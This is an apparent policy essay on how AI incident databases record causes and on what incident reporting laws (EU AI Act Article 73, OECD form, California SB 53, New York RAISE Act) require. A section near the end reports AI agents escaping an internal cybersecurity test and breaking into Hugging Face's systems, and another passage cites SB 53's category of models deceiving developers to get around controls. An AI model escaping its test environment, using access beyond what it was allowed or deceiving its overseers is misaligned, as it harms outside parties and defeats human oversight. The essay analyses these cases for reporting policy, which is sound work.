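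The database has fields for the "alleged" developer, deployer and harmed parties, and a name in one of them means only that a source supports the entry. In incident titles, editors write "allegedly" for a claim in a pending lawsuit, drop the word for an event that the company admits, and state a violation as fact once a court or regulator has found one. If the company settles without admitting anything, they still call the wrongdoing "alleged". Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a title is not a finding of technical causation or legal liability.

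None of these core fields is for causes. An editor could mention an overruled warning in the description, but descriptions are usually only about 500 characters long, and the guide tells editors to leave out speculation about motives. Most information about causes comes from taxonomies, sets of labels that researchers apply to the incidents afterwards.

Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, use Incident 72 to demonstrate a taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). The annotator starts with the system's goal, translation, which is clear from the news reports. Earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate, suggest which methods and faults to look for. According to one news passage, Facebook had recently switched to neural networks, so the annotator records "neural network" as a method.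 According to another, Arabic is hard to translate because it has so many dialects. From this and experts' general knowledge of such systems, the annotator infers two causes, "limited training data" and "distributional bias", the second roughly meaning that the training data represented some kinds of language better than others.

Both causes are educated guesses, because the annotator has not examined Facebook's software. GMF covers only technical causes, so the police's decision to act on the translation is not on the list.

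### What the cause fields can hold

The database also hosts a taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which mainly classifies harm, and two from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of which classifies causes.

| Taxonomy | What it records about causes | Several values allowed? | Place for an overruled warning or rushed launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
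| GMF | Technical failures, each "known" or "potential" | Yes | Only in free-text comments |
| CSET | Whether the technology is linked to the harm, and whether anyone meant it to do harm | No, one answer to each question | Only in free-text notes |
| MIT causal | Main entity, intent and timing | No, one value in each field | No |

Annotators recorded an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident in the first 41 incidents they labelled with GMF. They marked about half of all their labels "known" and half "potential". On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "known" means that the failure "almost certainly" contributed, in the annotator's opinion. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add the perspectives of specialists in governance and human factors, but the cause fields still cover only technical failures. Paeth and colleagues point out that GMF therefore does not suit incidents in which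 the technology worked as intended, such as many deepfakes.

CSET's annotators record whether they can clearly link the technology to the harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, one condition for a "yes" is that the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently. This is weaker than the editors' test, which requires that the harm *probably* would not have occurred. An annotator could mention a rushed launch in the notes, but a researcher would have to read every note to count rushed launches.

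MIT's causal taxonomy comes from a project that classified risks described in published research, not events. The entity field gives the main cause of the risk as AI, human or other. The intent field records whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing some goal, and the timing field records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the counts in each field add up to 988, so every incident evidently has exactly one value per field.

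An annotator would probably code the launch example as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The code would be the same if the company had tested the assistant carefully for a year and missed the fault. MIT's other taxonomy, which sorts incidents by type of risk, includes "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers that makes unsafe releases more likely. But dangerous medical advice would more naturally go under "lack of capability or robustness".

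Newer projects have copied this design. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of incidents from the news, allows several types of risk per incident but only one combination of entity, intent and timing.

### Half intentional, 2 per cent before release

The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker uses a language model to fill in these fields for every incident in the AI Incident Database. The model has tagged about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2 per cent as pre-deployment.

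The database's own page lists 416 of the 988 incidents (42 per cent) as intentional. The gap may come from newer incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses a later export of the tracker's data, which has 44,940 severity ratings at 30 per incident, or 1,498 incidents.

The intentional incidents are largely scams and other misuse, so the figure does not mean that developers intended half of the harm. The tracker's biggest risk domain is malicious actors, most of it fraud, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. The figure also leaves out deliberate acts with unintended results. In the launch example, the employee hid the failed test on purpose but presumably did not want to hurt patients, so the incident would count as unintentional.

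The 2 per cent figure is even easier to misread. The timing field records when the risk is presented as occurring, and systems rarely hurt members of the public before release. Nearly every incident in the news will therefore be classed as post-deployment, whatever caused it. In the launch example, all three causes came before the release and the harm came after it.

The definition of the field makes this worse. It gives a coding error as an example of a pre-deployment risk, but a coding error may hurt nobody until customers use the product. The language model that annotates the incidents can then record either the time of the error or the time of the injury, and the low figure suggests that it usually records the time of the injury. Testing before release might therefore prevent more than 2 per cent of incidents. Separate fields for when each cause arose and when the harm occurred would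 remove the ambiguity.

Evidence on the accuracy of the model's labels is also limited. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the labelling as a proof of concept. On an earlier page, *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Risk Repository said that a systematic validation study was still unfinished. The repository now reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but the tracker's page gives no figure and refers to a forthcoming article.

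The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the model with experts on 10 incidents. Even if the model had matched the experts on all 10, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent. Pre-deployment tags are so rare that a sample of 10 would probably include none. The repository sensibly advises users to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to check them by other means.

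Annotators can also agree closely on labels that don't capture an incident's causes. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta independently assigned each of 20 incidents to a single failure category and agreed on all 20, for a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 1, the maximum. But the engineer considered four of the cases ambiguous. In two of those, a model had invented legal advice or citations, and both people chose the legal liability category over hallucination, so they recorded the consequence and left out the mechanism. They agreed because they handled a forced choice in the same way, not because each incident had only one cause.

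### Two studies of causes and responses

Researchers find many more organisational causes when they have labels for them. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, taken from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Two researchers read the reports separately, labelled the causes and responsible entities, and met weekly to settle disagreements. They could give an incident several causes and responsible entities.

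| Type of cause | Share of the 202 incidents |
|---|---|
| Organisational, such as using data without consent | 58% |
| Human, such as abuse of AI tools | 34% |
| Technical, such as errors and bias | 12% |
| Developers' choice of harmful functions | 5% |
| Governmental, such as legal loopholes | 4% |

The most frequent responsible entities were AI developers and their partners.

By contrast, in MIT's labels AI is the main cause of 699 of the 988 incidents, or 71 per cent. Some of the difference comes from studying different incidents, but the categories probably account for much of it too. Suppose a shop's facial recognition system mistakes a customer for a thief and the staff throw her out. An annotator using MIT's fields has to choose either AI or human as the main cause, whereas the AIAAIC researchers could record the system's error, the staff's excessive trust in it and the shop's lack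 of safeguards.

Their scheme can also record a rushed launch or an overruled warning, though not very well. The label "poor business ethics" covers companies that deliberately release untested or unsafe systems. The researchers applied it to a self-driving company that, according to a whistleblower, put growth ahead of safety and kept deploying technology with known problems. But the label also covers selling students' academic data, and the researchers filed a case of weak security after a rushed launch under "lack of data protection" instead. A count of "poor business ethics" cases therefore doesn't measure how often commercial pressure contributed to harm. The label is also a moral judgment, which would be unfair to managers who had good reasons to overrule an objection.

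The 58 per cent figure would not apply to car crashes or bad medical advice. The most common organisational cause was a lack of informed consent or transparency, which is close to the definition of a privacy incident. Similarly, the study lists "vague policy information" as the main cause of incidents involving unclear user agreements, which is nearly circular.

The researchers could assign several causes to each incident, but this also revealed little joint causation. They applied 229 labels, covering five types of cause, to the 187 incidents with a reported cause, so at most 42 incidents had causes of more than one type. The news reports may not have mentioned other causes. The researchers acknowledge that factors inside companies are under-represented because companies disclose so little. They also don't report how often they agreed before their weekly meetings.

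*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, but it is less useful for studying causes than its size suggests. It collected 9,705 media reports from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, and several reports can describe the same incident. The language model GPT-5-mini looked for actions that people took in response and found them in 6,893 reports. It then gave each report up to five of 32 labels, 23,994 labels in total.

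The study's conclusion refers to "root causes", but the labels describe responses, such as lawsuits, restrictions on a feature or denials of responsibility. A response is weak evidence of a cause. In an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, for example, the model identified YouTube's apology and its removal of more than 50 channels, but neither shows why the videos got past YouTube's checks. The dataset could still help researchers look for causes, because they could use its "incident investigation" label to find incidents that somebody had examined properly.

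Popchanovska and colleagues reviewed 300 of the classified articles by hand and counted a label as right if they agreed on it among themselves, but they give no agreement coefficient. Changing the instructions to the model changed the share of each category by only 1 to 3 per cent, which shows that the labels are stable but not that they are correct. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) does report accuracy for a similar task. On 200 AIAAIC incidents, GPT-4 Turbo matched human labels 87 per cent of the time for remedial actions and 79 per cent for the responsible stakeholders. Labels for causes could well be less accurate, because news stories often report who apologised or paid, but reporters may not know what caused the incident.

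### The case for several taxonomies

The AI Incident Database does not endorse any single taxonomy. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) explains that people can reasonably classify the same incident differently. An engineer might file Incident 72 under limited training data, while a civil rights lawyer might file it under a failure to check evidence before an arrest. Both labels would be right, and a database that allowed only one would be less useful to the person who needed the other.

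The objection is that nobody can compare counts based on different taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that classify why an incident happened, such as GMF and MIT's causal taxonomy, from those that classify the harm, such as CSET's. Even similar fields can treat intent differently. A scam that uses an ordinary voice generator is intentional under MIT's definition. CSET's annotators must say whether anyone "developed or deployed" the AI to do harm, which would include the scam, but the definition beneath the question mentions only systems *designed* to do harm.

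The taxonomies also cover different incidents. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. If two taxonomies show different patterns, the difference may come from how they label incidents or from which incidents they cover.

The AI Incident Database's *Taxonomy Policy*, on a test version of the site, favors taxonomies that researchers can map onto other major ones. Mapping works only where both taxonomies have a suitable category, and GMF has no equivalent of "poor business ethics". A better way to compare taxonomies would be to apply all of them to the same random sample of incidents. The editors could then keep several taxonomies, and readers could see how much each result depended on the choice of taxonomy.

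Even a single taxonomy would not make the counts reliable. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked at US incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. But using OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use, they estimated that the number of such conversations grew by a factor of only about 1.7. By the same estimate, conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, so the rate of harmful responses fell by more than 40 per cent.

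Some of the 12 incidents concerned one person, while others summarised harm to large groups, so the estimated total number of harmful conversations ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. The share of incidents with a certain cause can therefore be very different from the share of harm with that cause.

### Multiple labels, links and evidence grades

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format with added fields such as severity and causes. A causes field would help only if annotators could enter several causes, including decisions that people made. With suitable labels, they could record the early launch, the overruled objection and the concealed failure in the launch example. Annotators would probably agree less often than with a single label, because they would also have to decide how many causes to include, but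 that seems better than leaving causes out.

A list of labels still does not show how the causes combined, or whether one of them, such as commercial pressure, led to the others. Pittaras and McGregor describe a similar problem in GMF. When a biased model is opaque, engineers may be unable to diagnose or fix it. The annotator can record "distributional bias" and "lack of transparency", but not the connection between them.

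Databases could add two kinds of link, one for factors that worked together and one for a factor that led to another. But a short news story will rarely contain enough evidence to support a link, so annotators who had to supply one would often be guessing. It would make more sense to add links only for incidents with a detailed investigation or court judgment.

Evidence grades would be useful for every incident. GMF's "known" and "potential" labels are a start, but they record the annotator's confidence, not where the information came from. The editors of the AI Incident Database already distinguish allegations, admissions and official findings in titles, and could do the same for each cause. The tracker's export has columns for confidence and missing information, so the extra fields should not be hard to add.

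Each cause would need two grades, one for whether it happened and one for whether it contributed to the harm. For example, if internal emails in *Raine v. OpenAI* confirmed that Sam Altman had overruled staff who wanted more time for testing, the first grade would change to "established fact", but the second would remain "allegation".

Annotators also need a way to record that they do not know. Mengesha and colleagues abstain when the evidence cannot support even a rough estimate of harm. An annotator could similarly enter "not reported" when the sources do not say whether a warning was overruled. If the field is left blank, researchers may conclude that nobody objected, when the company may have kept the objection private.

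## What incident reports must say about causes

Many incident reporting laws cover only harm that an AI system caused, so a company often has to judge the cause before it knows whether it must report. It usually has to do this within days, before anyone has investigated. If it concludes that its system was not a cause, it files nothing, and the regulator may never learn that there was a decision to check. Editors of incident databases, by contrast, can leave the cause blank when nobody has reported one.

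### The OECD's question about causes

The OECD has designed a form that countries can adopt for voluntary or mandatory reporting. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out its 29 fields, of which only seven are mandatory. One of the seven, criterion 3, is about how the AI system was related to the incident. The submitter can choose several of these six answers and add others in free text:

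| Answer | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The system malfunctioned or gave a wrong output, and this was the main reason for the incident | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary role | Traffic software adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | The system missed something it was supposed to handle | A fraud detector overlooks suspicious payments |
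| Overreliance and intentional misuse | Someone trusted the system too much or abused it | A physician accepts a wrong treatment suggestion |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system worked as intended but broke the law | A system violates data protection rules |

"Contributing factor" here means a cause that played a secondary role, which is narrower than its meaning in air accident investigation. The submitter therefore has to rank the AI system against the other causes.

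The answers also overlap. A wrong treatment suggestion is an erroneous output, so the physician's case fits both "direct cause" and "overreliance". A model that makes wrong predictions because it was trained on flawed data also fits two answers. Perset and colleagues accept this overlap and invite submitters to select every answer that applies. That is better than forcing a single choice, as MIT's causal taxonomy does, but it makes totals hard to interpret. If one hospital ticks both boxes and another ticks only "overreliance", the number of direct causes depends partly on who filled in the form.

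In the launch example, the company could select "direct cause" for the dangerous advice. "Human error" is the closest option for what the managers and the employee did, but hiding a failed test is not an error, and overruling the objection may not have been one either. The early launch would have to go under "other". The patient could also submit the form, since the OECD wants anyone to be able to report, but would probably not know about the overruled objection, the hidden test or the early launch.

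This is mostly because the question is about the AI system's part in the incident, not why the company released it. Perset and colleagues suggest that separate guidelines could collect information about causes from people with privileged access. That makes sense for a form that outsiders can fill in, but it means the OECD form alone will rarely reveal an overruled objection.

### Article 73 and the but-for test

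Under the EU's AI Act, whether an incident must be reported can depend on a judgment about its causes. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually their developers, to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone died, and within two days for serious infrastructure disruption or certain infringements that affect several countries.

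The causal link is part of the definition, so a company cannot know that it has had a serious incident until it has a view on the cause. Paragraph 13 of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* sets out a but-for test, under which a malfunction is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. A malfunction can also cause harm through another person's decision, as when software misreads a scan and a physician then makes the wrong diagnosis.

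A likely link is enough, and the company can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. Under the draft, a company that doesn't yet know whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible should still send an initial report. The Commission could usefully give the same explicit instruction for companies that are unsure about causes.

The launch example easily passes the test. The company applies the test to the malfunction, which is the dangerous advice, and the patient would have been unharmed without it. The company does not have to choose between the overruled objection and the concealed test failure, so the difficulty courts face does not arise at this stage. It can establish that it owes a report without mentioning the launch date, the managers or the employee.

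However, Article 73 may not cover the assistant. For medical devices, it requires reports only of fundamental rights infringements, and injuries are reported under the separate rules on devices. If the assistant is not a medical device, it may well not count as high-risk. Article 73 may not cover the Commission's own example of the misread scan either, because software that diagnoses patients from scans is usually a medical device.

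The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft, such alterations include software updates, changes to log files and overwriting training data. A company that updates its AI model every week could destroy evidence of the causes through routine updates. The provider does not need permission to make these changes, so it can still fix a dangerous fault quickly.

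### Two failures that were each enough

The same problem with the but-for test arises when the second failure is outside the company's own system. For example, an emergency call centre might use software from two companies to judge how urgent each call is, and send an ambulance at once only if both programs rate the call as urgent. Both wrongly rate a heart attack as minor, the ambulance arrives late, and the caller dies.

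Each company can truthfully conclude that the caller would have died in the same way if its own program had worked correctly, because the other program would still have delayed the ambulance. Read literally, paragraph 13 requires neither company to report a death that their two faulty programs caused together.

The words "in its concrete form" do not help here, since either error alone would have led to exactly the same delay. They would help if one error had brought the death forward by an hour, because the death would not have occurred at that time without it. The allowance for likely causes doesn't help either, because nobody is uncertain about the facts. Oddly, reporting would work better if one company had never heard about the other's error, because it would then think its own program had caused the death and would report it.

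The call centre might fill the gap. Under the draft, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must tell the provider within 24 hours, and must also inform the authorities. The centre can see both errors and can tell that the ambulance would have left on time without them. But it would have to apply the test to the two errors together, and paragraph 13 describes the test for a single malfunction.

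The Commission could solve this by adopting the NESS test, but a company with 15 days to report needs something simpler. The company could assume that everyone else's systems worked properly and then ask whether its own error would have led to the harm. Both companies would then have to report. Some of these reports would concern errors that made no difference to the outcome, but a regulator who wants to prevent further deaths should still hear about them.

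### A flaw combined with a user's mistake

Paragraph 14 of the draft narrows the duty by limiting causation to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to "unexpected errors" by users.

Many incidents result from both a flaw in the program and a user's mistake. Suppose a call handler types a patient's age as 7 instead of 70. The program should flag an age that conflicts with the rest of the record, but it doesn't, and it rates the patient's chest pain as minor. Correcting either the age or the program would have prevented the harm, so the program's flaw passes the but-for test. Paragraph 14 may still remove the duty to report, depending on whether "due to" the handler's mistake means partly or wholly due to it. The draft does not specify which.

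The provider could also argue that the mistake was unexpected. Typing errors should count as expected, since everybody makes them. An unusual mistake is harder to classify, because nobody knows how common it is until people report it. If 20 call centres each have one incident involving the same unusual mistake, and the provider dismisses each as unexpected, the authorities will not see that the program's screen is confusing people. The Commission describes the reporting duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns, and this exclusion could hide some of those patterns.

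Other schemes treat users' mistakes differently. The OECD form lists user error as an answer to select. EU law on medical devices, which the draft quotes in a footnote, counts "use-error due to ergonomic features" as an incident, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss a mistake that its design encouraged.

There is a reasonable case for some exclusion, since a provider can't do much about a user who ignores every instruction, and authorities have limited time to read reports. But the question arises only when the program has malfunctioned or something else has gone wrong with it, so the number of extra reports should be manageable. If the Commission excluded only incidents due *solely* to an unexpected user error, it would keep most of the benefit and remove the ambiguity. The company that decides whether an error was unexpected also has a financial interest in the answer, which is another reason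 to keep the exclusion narrow.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The draft still has placeholders for examples, so companies should not treat the wording of paragraphs 13 and 14 as settled.

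Article 73 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk also apply. Those rules are in three sections on high-risk systems that the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed when it amended the Act in July. The sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

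Even then, the amended Act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. On that wording, a recruitment tool that a company launches in November 2027 and never significantly changes might never fall under Article 73, even if it harms applicants.

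### General-purpose models and the American laws

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, a separate duty already applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template whose fields follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert.

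The Code covers causes in much more detail than Article 73 does. A company that signs it agrees to describe the chain of events and provide a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the factors that contributed to them and any failure of safeguards. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This timetable suits incidents with joint causes, because the company in the launch example might not discover the concealed test until the second month. But the analysis starts from the model's outputs, and a company could complete it without mentioning that managers had overruled anyone.

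California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a much higher threshold. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this results in death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning broadly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous kinds of model behaviour;
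- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The developer has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that harm a model caused in combination with other software is excluded if the model did not "materially contribute" to it. This test handles joint causes better than the EU's draft. If each of two programs does enough on its own to shut down a power grid, neither is a but-for cause, but one could naturally say that both contributed materially.

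A Californian report has to include very little about causes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it must give the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model (one of the most powerful models). The statute also requires the reasons why the incident qualifies, and any claim about causes would naturally go there. Outsiders will learn little from the reports, because the public cannot obtain them through records requests. The Legislature and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on incidents starting in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025).

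New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, builds on California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Three days is too short for much of an investigation, but a company has some control over when the 72 hours begin. If it is unsure whether its model caused an injury, it can argue that it has not yet determined that an incident occurred.

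Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so there is no general federal equivalent. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The framework is a check on new models and, as far as the public knows, does not include a system for reporting incidents. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes any questions about incidents.

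| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the company must say about causes | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | Serious harm that a high-risk system caused or probably caused | 2, 10 or 15 days | Whether the system was a cause, followed by an investigation | Authority must take appropriate measures within 7 days |
| EU general-purpose models | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Chain of events and root cause analysis | Regular updates and a final report; AI Office can request more |
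| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe of certain kinds, or dangerous deception | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Why the incident qualifies | State summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Incidents broadly like California's | 72 hours | Broadly as in California | New state office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US federal | No general duty | None | Nothing | Framework not public |

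The launch example would probably not trigger a report in California, even if the patient died, because nobody lost control of the model and one death would not count as a catastrophe. In the EU, the medical company might not have to report the death under Article 73, even though it could best explain the causes. But if its assistant ran on another company's model with systemic risk, that model's maker might have to report it, despite knowing nothing about the early launch.

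### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case is a useful test of reporting rules because the agents had clearly caused the break-in.

California officials nevertheless said no report was due. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

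That reading is understandable. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or a catastrophe, and none was reported. The fourth, deception, is more arguable because it depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, whether the test was designed to provoke deception, and how much the behaviour revealed about the risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably be unsure about all of these after 15 days. So the causal question was easy in this case, and the severity of the harm decided the outcome.

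OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the AI Act may not have required the report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The text can be read either way on whether a company must report. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models, so the Commission fills the gap with guidelines and the Code of Practice. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which supports a duty to report. But the Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. If an unreleased model carried out the same break-in during a test, the company would have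 a stronger argument that it had no duty to report. It makes little sense for the duty to depend on a release date, because the victim suffers the same break-in either way.

The notification did lead to some follow-up. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices in response. The answers should help the Commission judge whether the companies are improving, but they are less likely to establish why a particular incident happened unless the Commission also asks for the underlying evidence.

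### Near misses and independent investigation

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, responded to the Hugging Face case with seven proposals in Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026). The paper recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, clear rules about which data developers must preserve, and trials of "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly. The remaining proposals are for more reliable ways to trace AI agents' actions, and for developers to fix failures and share what they learn.

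Near misses cause no harm, so a company reporting one would have to judge whether its system *could* have caused harm. This can be even harder than judging whether a system did cause harm. Almost any wrong answer from a medical assistant could hurt someone. If an assistant has 10 million conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000, a rule requiring a report for each dangerous answer would produce 100 reports a day.

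The burden is therefore a serious objection to a broad rule. On fundamental rights, the Commission similarly warns in its draft that without a filter, authorities would receive information that needs no action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* also stresses getting actionable information to the right people, though the Forum is an industry body whose members would have to do the reporting.

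A narrower rule could avoid most of the burden by listing reportable events that a company can observe without analysing causes, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. That would have covered the Hugging Face incident and the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that Mission Local describes as outside SB 53. Companies could report minor failures as totals every few months. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so periodic reporting would not be new to them.

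The case for independent investigation is stronger. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face incident, but they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and responded. They could therefore learn a good deal about the agents but much less about the company's decisions. If the company in the launch example set the same terms, investigators might explain the dangerous advice without reading the safety team's objection. A government that required an investigation could set the scope itself.

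Independent investigations are expensive and can expose trade secrets and security weaknesses. Few people have both the technical skill to conduct them and no ties to the companies. GovAI would limit investigations to sufficiently serious cases, which addresses much of this, but the company alone should not decide which cases qualify. Otherwise the same causal judgment could let it avoid both filing a report and being investigated.

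### Reporting and self-incrimination

Like other safety records, an incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it, so companies have good reason to be cautious in describing causes. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but the facts in a report can still be damaging. California's exemption from public records requests also does not by itself settle what a court could order a company to hand over.

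The 2024 proposal *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It is unclear how much more candid this would make companies, so GovAI's plan to pilot the idea is sensible. Wei and Heim list uses for incident information that depend on candour, including finding new risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance.

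A safe harbour could protect the company but leave the victim worse off. If reporting the concealed test made the company in the launch example immune from lawsuits, the patient would lose any claim for compensation. If the court instead only refused to admit the report as evidence, the patient could still use the original test results, emails and witnesses. The company would have less to fear from an honest report, and the patient would lose only a convenient summary. This works only if the company has kept the originals, so GovAI's proposal on preserving data should come first or at the same time.

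A safe harbour for the company would also do little for the employee who hid the test, who might still face dismissal or prosecution. That employee might therefore stay silent, and the company cannot report what it doesn't know. Protecting staff who come forward might reveal more about this kind of cause than protecting their employer, though it would be hard to justify protecting someone whose dishonesty had injured a patient.

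## How investigators and auditors find contributing factors

A company usually has to file its first incident report before anyone knows much about the causes. Finding them takes an investigator with time, access to the evidence and a method. Air crash investigators have the most practice, and many proposals for investigating AI incidents borrow from them.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

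The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes in the United States and selected accidents on roads, railways, ships and pipelines. It cannot fine anyone or write rules, so its influence comes from its findings and recommendations. Investigators first build a factual record from wreckage, data recorders, interviews and maintenance files. Companies involved in the accident can join the investigation as "parties" and lend technical experts, but the board excludes anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The staff then draft an analysis and a statement of probable cause, and in major cases the board's members vote on the draft.

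The board's statement on a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 shows the usual form. The probable cause had two parts. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane towards a barrier because of the system's limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers' attention contributed to the crash. A crash cushion that state agencies had left damaged after an earlier collision contributed to the driver's injuries. Repairing the cushion would not have prevented the crash, but the driver might have survived if it had been repaired.

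Investigators have no formula for deciding whether a factor is a probable cause, a contributing factor or neither. When a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, the National Transportation Safety Board agreed that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots. Its chairman, Deborah Hersman, wanted to list fatigue as a contributing factor. The other two members outvoted her because they thought the evidence could not establish how much fatigue had affected the pilots' mistakes. Congress still ordered new rest rules for pilots in 2010, so a factor can be addressed even if investigators don't list it.

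Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigations, makes preventing accidents their sole objective and requires investigators to work separately from any proceedings about blame or liability. This separation is hard to achieve in practice. Investigators of the Colgan crash gave its probable cause as the captain's "inappropriate response" to a stall warning, a description few readers would consider neutral.

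The annex allows a contributing factor to be a combination of events. In the launch example, investigators could list the overruled objection and the concealed test failure together as one factor, since removing both would have prevented the harm.

### Australia's evidence threshold

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau has a more explicit procedure, which Walker and Bills (2008) set out in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*. Investigators ask whether a suspected factor existed, whether it influenced the accident, and whether it is important enough to analyse even if it had no influence. To call it a contributing factor, they must conclude that without it the accident would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have arisen. "Probably" means a likelihood above about 66 per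 cent.

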